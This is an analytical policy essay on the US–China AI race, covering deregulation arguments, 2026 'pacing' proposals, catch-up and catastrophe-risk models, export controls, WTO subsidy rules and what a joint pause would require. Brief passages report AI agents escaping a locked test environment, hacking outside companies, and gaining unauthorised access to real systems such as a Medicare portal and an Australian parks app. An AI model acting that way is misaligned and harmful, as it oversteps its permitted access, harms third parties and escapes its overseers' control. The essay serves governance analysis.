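Abiri, who teaches law in China, sets aside the question of whether a race exists and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. He calls the doctrine he opposes the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. He argues that this can be true only if three premises all hold:

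- **Durable lead:** a burst of speed produces an advantage that rivals cannot quickly erase.
- **Low drag:** safety rules cost enough time or money to matter in the race, so removing them produces a real gain. (The name suggests the opposite, but this is how he defines it.)
- **Net security benefit:** the security gained by reaching the frontier first exceeds the new dangers that come from getting there with little oversight.

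Abiri cites the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models as evidence against a durable lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

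He attributes the convergence to falling costs and the spread of models and expertise. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years. Developers released about two-thirds of new foundation models openly in 2023, researchers often changed employers, and the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train a model comparable to one of OpenAI's, though its total development costs were probably much higher.

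These figures overstate the convergence somewhat. When two models both approach a perfect score on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one remains much better at harder tasks. A country that always stays six months ahead also has a durable advantage, even though its rivals soon match each breakthrough.

The best reply to Abiri uses his own evidence. If followers are only months behind, even a modest delay could let them overtake the leader. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the follower keeps its current pace. A rule that slows the leader by 5 per cent would erase the lead in ten years, and one that slows it by 25 per cent would do so in two.

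Whether the follower would keep its pace depends on how it has been catching up. If Chinese developers rely mainly on copying American methods, slowing the Americans would slow them too, and the United States would keep much of its lead. If they advance mainly through their own discoveries, the calculation above is about right. Abiri offers evidence of both. Leaks and open releases help followers copy, while DeepSeek's efficient training was partly its own achievement under American chip controls. How long a lead lasts is therefore weaker evidence of what a country would lose by regulating than he suggests.

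Abiri's evidence on drag comes mostly from outside AI. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut authorisation time by 40 per cent, and participating firms raised about 15 per cent more funding. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge fees and set deadlines. IBM reported that common standards for recording the origin of data more than halved its data-clearance times. Abiri also cites a review of 58 studies to support the claim that environmental rules can stimulate innovation.

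Most of this evidence shows that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, not that a review is faster than no review. The drug regulator still takes almost ten months, and IBM chose its standards voluntarily. Baidu's six-month delay is more direct evidence, and it shows that AI rules can slow a developer down, although Abiri uses it to show that China regulates AI seriously. He accepts that badly designed rules do harm, citing American banking reforms that raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

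His stronger point is that some rules slow developers more than others. A firm can plan for requirements with a fixed timetable, but it may not be able to plan for uncertain liability. An official who says that regulation will make the country lose the race should therefore be able to name the rule and estimate the delay. For example, requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders would make biological attacks harder without delaying any AI developer.

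On security, Abiri expects an unregulated race to spread tools for cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, put biological weapons within reach of more people in the medium term, and eventually produce AI systems that nobody controls. Rivals would acquire the same capabilities within months, so the leader would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary advantage.

Someone can accept all of those dangers and still want the lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that AI would pose grave threats to national security within two or three years, but also that a pause would hand power to adversaries. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, but only one that would preserve the American lead over China. He argues that the leader can use its advantage to defend itself and set rules. Abiri grants that deregulation might be rational if a single year of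 superiority brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence. The disagreement therefore depends on the size of the winner's advantage, which nobody has measured.

Abiri also chose an extreme version of the doctrine. Few officials would say that an extra month is worth more than any reduction in risk, however large. A more careful opponent of regulation needs to show only that the advantage lost through a particular rule outweighs the gain in safety, and for some rules it will.

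If deregulation brings no lasting lead, little extra speed and less security, as Abiri concludes, a country would gain by regulating, no matter what its rivals did. In Kenneth Oye's terms, this is Harmony, and governments that deregulate are making a mistake rather than playing a best response. Abiri explains the mistake by the interests of companies, which want freedom from oversight, and politicians, who want a simple story. His title, "Mutually Assured Deregulation", suggests a different situation, a trap in which no country can stop deregulating unless the others do too.

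### Other explanations for weak rules

Several causes other than an equilibrium could produce the same delays. They differ in what should make the rules weaker or stronger.

| Explanation | Rules should weaken when | Rules should strengthen when |
|---|---|---|
| **Race between countries** | A rival gains ground | The country's lead becomes safe, or a rival accepts similar rules |
| **Lobbying** | Affected firms object, even without foreign rivals | Those firms want rules or lose influence |
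| **Lack of expertise** | Rules require difficult technical judgements | Regulators acquire staff, tests and standards |
| **Uncertainty about harm** | Evidence of danger is thin | Serious incidents or dangerous capabilities appear |
| **Party politics** | A party hostile to regulation takes power | Its opponents take power |
| **Race talk** | Officials say a rival is racing, whether or not it is | Officials stop believing it |

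Recent AI policy shows clear signs of lobbying. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state rules and offered a voluntary partnership, while Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. Trump's order of December 2025 and the White House framework of March 2026 had much the same aims. Industry pressure also preceded the shorter review period in the June order and the new Colorado law. Lobbying explains what happened to Colorado's original law better than the race does, because that law dealt with uses that matter little to the contest with China.

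Yet the government did not simply follow the companies. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated safety slowdown, which Trump and his allies rejected. If lobbying fully explained federal policy, the companies' reversal should have changed it. However, firms may ask for something different in private than they do in public, and the White House accord placed no legally enforceable requirements on its signatories.

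A lack of expertise accounts for some delays but not for the federal campaign against state laws. The EU delayed partly because it was waiting for standards. The June order gave American agencies 60 days to create a confidential test of models' hacking abilities, as a government that needed better information would do. But a government that merely felt unready to write rules would have no reason to sue states that had written their own, since it could learn from what happened in California.

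The June order also fits the view that uncertainty about harm holds back regulation, since it covers cybersecurity, where models had most clearly shown dangerous abilities. More evidence came in September, when OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability and Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The federal government responded with the voluntary accord. Garekar thinks significant safety legislation is unlikely before a major incident. If binding rules followed a serious attack while Chinese competition remained just as strong, uncertainty would have been a bigger obstacle to regulation than the race.

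Democrats and Republicans agree more about winning the AI race than about how to regulate AI. In his farewell address President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, but he also wanted safeguards. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, but alarm over it peaked on 27 January, when Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. That day David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order. The revocation cannot have been a response to that alarm, because it came first, though Trump may have had earlier Chinese progress in mind.

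Party does not explain everything either, since Republicans helped defeat the ten-year ban and Democrats rejected a draft that a Democrat had helped write. A clearer test begins in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. If the House then passes stronger rules while China's position is unchanged, party politics will have mattered more than China's progress. The president could still veto those rules, so the votes will be better evidence than the final outcome.

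Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation is that talk of a race helps to create one. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how this can happen. It compares what American officials, Chinese state media and online commenters in both countries wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1 appeared. Officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, which they or others later cite as proof of the race. For example, American export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China. When DeepSeek succeeded with that chip, a congressional committee took this as evidence that the controls leaked and that more were needed. Chinese state media concluded from the same success that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself.

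Online commenters often cared about things other than the race. Americans on Reddit discussed Nvidia's share price, while engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. This suggests that the race is not the only natural way to interpret such an event. The race could still be real, because governments rather than commenters decide chip exports and military budgets, and two governments that both act on the belief that they are racing are in a real contest.

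An equilibrium explanation can therefore include race talk. Enough alarming speeches can move two countries to the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, but they don't change the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma.

How a government responds to a rival's restraint can help to distinguish these cases. Sacks treated China's supposed lack of rules as an argument against American ones, so evidence of strict Chinese rules should have weakened his objection. If it did not, either the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma or the objection had another source, such as lobbying or a belief that the harms are slight. China's cabinet has said it will speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. If China passes a law that clearly slows its own leading developers and Washington responds by tightening its rules, the two governments were probably in a stag hunt. If Washington keeps its rules unchanged, researchers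 could tell a prisoner's dilemma from a domestic cause by checking whether it adopts rules that would not weaken its position in the race, since a government held back only by competition would adopt them.

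## What one government can do alone

If lobbying or party politics keeps a government's AI rules weak, the government can strengthen them without any rival's help. If competition with other countries keeps them weak, the government still has options that fall between racing and stopping. Much of the 2026 debate over these options concerned "pacing", or controlling how fast developers improve their most capable systems.

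### The 2026 proposals

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week after OpenAI disclosed this, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not yet ask for a slowdown, and they acknowledged that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone.

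The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, replied with measures that Washington could take without China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has four options:

- **Pause:** developers stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Compute floors:** developers use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, most of which they publish.
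- **Model lag:** developers may use AI in their own research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
- **Risk ceiling:** outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company must stay below a limit, such as 1 per cent per month.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a three-step slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed his company to the first step, giving outside evaluators employee-like access. The other two steps are for democratic countries to coordinate limits on speed and for talks to be held with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within a day, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already dissented.

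Leavy (2026) sided with Trump against the plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei rejects a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, but says authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026) makes the opposite objection to Leavy's in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

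### How long a leader can wait

How far a leader can slow down depends on how quickly its rival would catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at speed a, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month, so its total speed is a + δG. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

(1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a) months.

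Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to copy. A follower six months behind therefore needs more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. In Gan's main scenario it needs 12 months, because diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its initial progress. In a simpler version, in which research does not speed up over time, diffusion supplies 80 per cent. The follower in that version closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and takes more than eight to close the rest.

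Gan derived the 81 per cent from judgements by the AI Futures Project, which put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan assumed a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, then worked out how much diffusion those figures require. With the same catch-up time, the simpler version gives 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. Because the calculation assumes the 12 months, the 81 per cent cannot serve as evidence that a leader has a year to spare.

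A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the simpler version, the follower never overtakes a leader that keeps at least a fifth of its old speed. But the gap still shrinks. After a year at half speed, it is half as wide, and the follower could catch a stopped leader in about eight months instead of 12. A government that slows its developers early therefore can't stop them for as long later before the follower catches up. This matters in Gan's scenario, which places three quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

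In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's AI computing power. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could match the Chinese lab's research with a fraction of its own computing power and use the rest for safety and security.

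Parrack's figures support a slowdown more than a full stop. They imply that a Chinese lab does its own research at about half the speed of an American one, whereas Gan assumes that the follower works at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed. With Parrack's figure and Gan's other assumptions, the follower would take six to eight months to catch a leader that stopped.

Slowing down may also lose less time than it appears to, because accidents cause delays too. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after their July incidents, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

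In one of Gan's simulations, the leader waits 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader still finishes first because it has more computing power when it restarts. Finishing first would help little if the follower could use its temporary lead to do lasting harm.

The clearest sign of failure would be that a follower keeps its pace after the leader slows. This would mean that the follower's own research matters more than the leader had assumed, and the leader would have to speed up again sooner than planned.

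### Why a domestic rule can raise the world's risk

A rule that makes the leader's AI safer can still raise the chance that a catastrophe happens somewhere. Gan simulated rules much like those of the AI Futures Project. In the simulation, the follower races throughout and learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe | Part caused by the follower | Chance if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
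|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| **Pause 12 months for safety research** | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| **Pause 12 months, serving only customers** | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| **Compute floors** | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| **Model lag** | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| **Risk ceiling** | 97% | 47% | 99% |

If Gan ignores the follower, the risk ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the model lag lowers it to 68. When the follower is included, both rules are worse for the world than racing. They slow the leader mainly late in the takeoff, when systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same capability with less safety knowledge. Compute floors do better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

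This ranking contradicts the AI Futures Project, which considers a well-run risk ceiling the ideal rule. The group wants most of the delay to come late, when more capable AI could help with safety research. Gan's scenario leaves out that benefit because it assumes a month of safety research is as productive early in the takeoff as late. His ceiling also never loosens, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax the ceiling if China accelerated. But the group concedes that slowing down earlier might be better if rivals can easily steal or copy models.

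The percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent risk also come from the AI Futures Project's example. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead, the best pause the leader can make alone leaves a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The last column shows how much the results depend on another assumption, that the first country to finish can end the danger from both. Without it, a 12-month pause for safety research lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. If the follower also adopted half of the leader's progress in safety, the risk after the pause would be 47 per cent. A leader could therefore gain by sharing safety research with its rival, as long as the research did not also reveal how to build more capable systems.

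### Support with conditions

A government can combine safety rules, which usually slow development, with subsidies, which usually speed it up, by subsidising only developers that follow the rules. In the earlier export illustration, a rule adds 0.3 to the cost of each unit, and a country that adopts it alone gains only if the rule removes more than about 38 per cent of the harm done by each unit its firm makes. If the government also pays a complying firm 0.3 per unit, the firm sells as much as it did before the rule, its rival gains nothing, and the threshold falls to 30 per cent. If raising a dollar of public money costs the economy $1.17, the threshold is about 35 per cent.

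Conditions on government support work only on firms that want the support. Shenzhen pays up to half of some firms' computing costs, so it could demand a lot in return. The largest developers can turn down a grant but still need electricity and building permits. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in the United States. Congress could reserve the fastest approvals for operators that let auditors check how they use their computing power.

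A government that owns computing power can reserve it for projects that meet safety standards. Any government can also refuse to buy AI systems without evidence that they have been tested, though this may leave it with fewer suppliers and rule out some of the best products.

Governments also find it hard to enforce conditions on a project they badly want. The US Department of Commerce dropped Intel's remaining milestones when it took shares in the company. Signs that conditions are failing would include frequent waivers and developers turning down support to avoid them.

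### Access to the home market

A government can take AI models off its own market or restrict access to them without foreign help, whether the seller is domestic or foreign. This gives it more leverage than offering grants, because a developer can refuse a grant more easily than it can give up a large market. In June 2026, according to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

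A national rule on AI products works when developers' profit from selling in the country exceeds the cost of compliance. Much of the burden falls on users, who may get new products late or not at all. The rule is failing if developers withdraw and residents keep using the same models through foreign services.

Testing a model before sale also comes too late to prevent accidents inside a company. Parrack reports that during the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia. Checking only the products sold in Australia would not have prevented this. A condition on how developers train and test their models, like the AI version of the EU's carbon border charge, could cover such accidents, but Australian officials would need a way to verify compliance.

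### Rules that cost little time

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that making AI safer doesn't have to slow it down. It recommends that governments avoid overregulation in the short term and find policies that reduce risk with little harm to innovation. A country in a race can adopt such rules alone. In the earlier racing example, a rule that cut the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points was worth adopting even if it lowered the country's chance of winning by up to 6.5 points.

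Reporting rules are the most obvious step a government can take alone. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a few large American developers regularly and confidentially tell the federal government how far they have automated their own research. States could still set stricter rules, and the scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures.

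Larsen and Dean also propose a more demanding rule, a 15 per cent cap on computing power for capability work. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. But a government could not enforce the cap without the disclosures. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed way of slowing AI if nobody works out a better one first. The disclosures give them a chance to prepare before they have to decide.

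Public disclosure can hurt a leader more than confidential reporting does. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours a return to the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published detailed information about how it built GPT-3. That would help outside experts study AI, but it would also help followers copy the leader's methods. A government can avoid much of this problem by publishing reports of accidents and keeping technical details confidential.

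A reporting rule reduces danger only if companies report serious incidents and somebody acts on the reports. If victims or journalists discover those incidents before the regulator does, companies are not reporting properly. The rule is also failing if the regulator receives alarming reports and never asks a developer to change anything.

### Slowing the rival

A government that fears being overtaken can try to slow its rival instead of speeding up its own firms. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China as early as 2019 and of AI chips in 2022, and tightened the chip rules in each of the next three years. Smugglers still supplied China with some advanced chips.

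Chinese developers could also use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

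Controls are tempting because they help the country that imposes them compete, whereas regulating its own firms would make competing harder. Suppose that in the export illustration both governments subsidise their firms, the product is harmless, and country 1 raises firm 2's costs by 3 per unit. Country 1's welfare rises from 11.52 to 25.92, before counting any lost chip sales, and country 2's falls from 11.52 to 0.72.

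Critics say such controls provoke more foreign subsidies, and the illustration suggests that they are right about chips but not about AI firms. Government 2's best subsidy for its AI firm falls from 2.4 to 0.6 per unit because the firm has become less competitive. For chips, suppose country 2's chip maker has costs 6 per unit higher than a foreign supplier's, demand is the same as in the export illustration, and all the buyers are in country 2. If the government counts those buyers' gains, its best subsidy is 6 per unit whether or not the foreign supplier is present. When controls remove that supplier, the domestic chip maker's sales rise from 4 units to 6, so the total subsidy rises from 24 to 36.

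China's record is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The third phase of its state chip fund, which came after the 2022 controls, is about as large as the first two phases combined. But China started the fund in 2014, so it would probably have subsidised chips even without the controls.

Anthropic supports controls because it believes they protect the democracies' lead in computing power, but it also competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach risks conflict and could upend progress towards a global safety framework. The November curbs were already straining the truce between the two countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

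Protecting research from theft and copying may achieve as much as restricting chips. In Gan's model, a leader that halts stays ahead for 12 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, extends this to 13.5 months, and halving the diffusion of the leader's research to the follower extends it to 14.9. Gan did not estimate what either would cost or whether a government could manage it. The AI Futures Project points out that slowing the leader would also reduce diffusion.

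The pace of Chinese releases will be one test of the November rule. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign data centres. If Moonshot and its competitors keep releasing equally large improvements on their old schedule, either the rule will have failed or the chips will have mattered less than the US government believed.

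### Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he does not think the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Competing companies can profit by agreeing to sell less, much as the two governments in the export illustration could gain at the buyers' expense by jointly taxing exports. Governments therefore have good reason to be suspicious when competitors ask to coordinate.

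The objection is weaker against limits on research than against limits on sales. Under the compute floors, developers would move computing power from research to customers, which should lower prices. But a limit on research could still preserve the existing ranking of companies, since those behind would find it harder to overtake the leaders through research. Confining the rules to the largest developers, as ARI proposes, at least spares new companies the paperwork. A government can also choose the auditors and set the limits itself.

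### Leaders, followers and middle powers

How much a country gives up by adopting a policy depends on its position in the AI race. The table compares a leader, a close follower and a middle power, meaning a country with a substantial economy but no developer near the frontier.

| Option | Leader | Close follower | Middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow its own developers** | Uses up part of its lead | Loses little speed while it can copy the leader | Hardly affects the frontier |
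| **Attach conditions to support** | Weak against rich firms, except over power and permits | Strong if developers depend on state money or computing power | Strong over local firms and public buyers |
| **Control its market** | Affects its own leading developers directly | Works best on domestic firms if foreign models are already absent | Depends on the size of the market |
| **Require reports** | Covers the most advanced research | Covers systems close to the frontier | Covers mainly accidents and local use |
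| **Slow its rival** | Can protect its methods and may control key inputs | Cannot withhold methods the leader already has | Possible only if it supplies something essential |

A close follower can regulate and lose less ground than the usual argument suggests. In the simpler version of Gan's model, a follower that permanently halved its own research would go from six months behind to just under seven, because most of its progress comes from the leader. It would fall much further behind if the leader stopped publishing and secured its models. By halving its research, the follower would also give up most of its chance of taking the lead, so the policy suits a government that wants to use AI well more than one that must come first.

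China may be closer to the first kind. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence and wanted to use AI as a practical tool. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin dismisses the belief that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. But China spent the year closing the gap, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second.

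The size of the gap matters less if a small lead brings little power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

Strict rules on use may delay useful products in a middle power, but a bigger problem is that decisions made elsewhere can harm it, as happened to Australia when OpenAI's agents got into its systems. The November chip rule creates a similar problem for countries that host data centres, whose operators may now need American permission to serve Chinese customers. A country that makes something the leaders cannot replace, as the Netherlands does with advanced chipmaking machines, has more influence over these foreign decisions.

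## What an agreement between governments needs in order to hold

The leading country can slow down alone only until its rival catches up. If both countries slow down together, neither loses ground and both have more time to work on safety. But each could then gain by secretly speeding up again, so an agreement lasts only while both governments expect to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

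### Why restraint can pay when the game repeats

In the export illustration, each country gets 16 when neither government subsidises its firm. A government that promises restraint and then secretly pays 2.4 per unit gets 17.92. Once both subsidise, each gets 11.52. In a single round, a government does better by subsidising secretly. But governments set subsidies every year, so each can withhold subsidies until it sees the other subsidise, then subsidise in every later period. The threat to subsidise in return is believable because subsidising is the best response to a rival that subsidises.

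Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one, and let L be the number of periods before the other side sees the cheating. It is easiest to count only what a government gets above the 11.52 it can expect after a collapse. Restraint earns an extra 4.48 in every period, which is worth 4.48/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating earns an extra 6.4 for L periods and nothing afterwards, which is worth 6.4(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

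4.48 ≥ 6.4(1 − δᴸ), or δᴸ ≥ 0.3.

If the other government sees the cheating after one period, any δ of 0.3 or more is enough. When δ is 0.9, δᴸ is 0.31 after 11 periods and 0.28 after 12, so the other side must discover the cheating within 11 periods. (A cheat would do slightly better with a subsidy of 3, but the limit is still 11.)

The weight a government places on the future depends on its patience and on how long it expects the agreement to last. A government that expects the agreement to end soon has less to lose by breaking it. With a δ of 0.95 a year, restraint holds for delays of up to 23 years. If there is also an even chance, every four years, that a new government on either side abandons the agreement, the effective δ drops to about 0.8 and the longest delay to five years.

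A threat never to cooperate again is hard to believe, because after a breach both governments would want to restore the agreement. A temporary punishment can be enough to deter cheating if discovery is quick. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, one period in which both governments subsidize is enough to deter cheating that the other side discovers after one period. The punishment has to last four periods if discovery takes five, and 16 if it takes ten.

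In this example, governments that care about relative position are easier to bind, because although cheating is more tempting, a collapse of the agreement is also worse for them. If each government counts half of the rival firm's profit as a loss, joint restraint is worth 8 to each, the best secret subsidy is worth 14.4, and the subsidy war is worth −18. The condition becomes δᴸ ≥ 0.2, and the limit at a δ of 0.9 rises to 15 periods.

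Repetition doesn't help if one country prefers the subsidy war to joint restraint, as the much stronger country did in an earlier example. It also fails in theory if everyone knows which period will be the last. Neither government has a reason to hold back in that period, so holding back in the one before can't secure the other's restraint later. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the agreement fails from the start.

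### How the world's subsidy rules work

The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are the main attempt to stop governments from subsidising against each other. *Modern industrial policy and the WTO* (Bown, 2023) adopts the economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger's interpretation that large countries are in a prisoner's dilemma because they can use trade policy to push costs onto one another, and that the WTO helps them coordinate on a better outcome. In terms of the repeated game, the WTO's rules define cheating, its judges decide whether a government has cheated, and its limits on retaliation set the punishment.

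Under the trade rules that applied before 1995, a government could complain if a foreign subsidy kept its exports out of the subsidising country, and it could tax subsidised imports into its own market. But it had no remedy if the subsidy took sales from its firms in a third country, as in the export illustration. Negotiators closed this gap with the WTO's subsidies agreement, partly because they were worried about subsidies to the aircraft makers Airbus and Boeing.

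The World Trade Organization's subsidies agreement bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic inputs. A government can challenge any other subsidy aimed at particular firms or industries if it can show harm. Support available to every firm is exempt. These limits can discourage useful subsidies, because a subsidy that corrects a market failure often has to target one industry. Leahy and Neary found that when much of a firm's research spills over to its rivals, a strict ban on subsidies could leave all the producing countries worse off.

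The WTO's punishments are mild. It cannot stop a government from doing anything, and it usually authorises only enough retaliation to restore the balance of trade between the two sides. A government can also pay to keep its policy. Bown notes that the United States paid Brazil $147.3 million a year after losing a case about cotton subsidies.

A more basic weakness is that retaliation ends when the subsidy does and does not compensate for earlier years. In the illustration, a government that can stop as soon as it loses gets 17.92 for L periods and 16 from then on, which is better than 16 throughout, whatever the value of δ. A remedy that only ends the cheating therefore does not deter it, unless a breach also hurts the government later, for example because its rivals trust it less.

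WTO members filed 593 disputes between 1995 and 2019, but fewer than 80 challenged a subsidy directly. They asked for consultations over China's subsidies only 16 times between 2001 and 2019. Bown gives several reasons. The evidence usually belongs to companies, which may not want to anger the government of a country where they also invest. A subsidy often harms several countries, so each would rather let another pay for the case. And by the time anyone can prove the harm, the subsidised industry is already established.

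The Airbus-Boeing dispute shows how long a response to a breach can take. The United States brought its case against European support for Airbus in 2004, and the WTO authorised retaliation only in 2019. Both sides had already argued about the subsidies for decades, so the delay was not in discovering them. L should therefore cover the whole time until a breach has consequences. If L is 15 years, a government would stick to restraint only if it gave each year at least 92 per cent of the weight it gave the year before. The retaliation came too late to prevent the subsidies, but it was costly enough to bring both sides to a truce in 2021.

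Enforcement has since weakened. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can therefore stall the ruling by appealing.

### Whether the rules would catch support for AI

Support counts as a subsidy under WTO rules only if it is a financial contribution from a government or public body and gives the recipient a benefit. Much of the help governments give their AI industries would be hard to fit into that definition.

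| Support for AI | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| **Payments for exports, or grants that require domestic chips** | Banned |
| **Grants or cheap computing power for chosen firms** | Open to challenge if a rival can prove harm |
| **Cheap electricity** | Open to challenge if only data centres get it, exempt if all firms do |
| **Generous government contracts** | Open to challenge for goods such as servers, doubtful for services |
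| **Fast permits or exemptions from safety tests** | Not a subsidy, because no money or resource changes hands |
| **Loose copyright rules on training data** | Not a subsidy, for the same reason |

A government can also get around a ban by slightly redesigning a subsidy. Bown notes that the agreement bars a government from paying a carmaker to use local steel, but not from giving an equivalent subsidy to the steelmaker. Similarly, a government barred from paying AI developers to use domestic chips could subsidise the chip makers, and its rivals would then have to prove harm.

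Controls on chip exports can also work like a subsidy. Bown points out that restricting exports of an input helps domestic users of that input and hurts foreign ones, as a subsidy to the domestic users would. American limits on chip sales to China therefore help American AI developers without any payment that the subsidies agreement could cover.

The agreement also applies only to goods, so it covers chips and servers but not services such as foreign customers' paid access to an AI model or a cloud computer. The WTO's agreement on services contains little about subsidies beyond a promise to negotiate.

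A stricter treaty on AI subsidies could make AI less safe. Barrett found that weak pollution standards help exporters less efficiently than direct subsidies do. If a treaty removed the subsidies, governments would have more reason to weaken their standards instead. Two governments that want to end a subsidy contest in AI would therefore need to agree on minimum safety rules at the same time.

### What a pause in frontier AI would require

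An agreement to slow frontier AI cannot rely entirely on the threat of later punishment. That threat can help sustain a subsidy truce because a government that breaks the truce gains only a little each year, so its rival has years to respond. But a government that secretly advances its AI might gain a lead so large that its rival could no longer punish it. The rival has to discover the violation and act before that point, and the time it has to do so is the response window.

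Gan uses this idea to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Under that plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only at audited sites.

A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer. In the scenario from the previous section, a 12-month joint pause with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, only slightly better than the 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone. But a lone leader has to restart after 12 months or lose its lead, while a joint pause can continue, lowering the risk to 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. These low figures again assume that whoever finishes first ends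 the danger from both countries. Without that assumption, even a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe.

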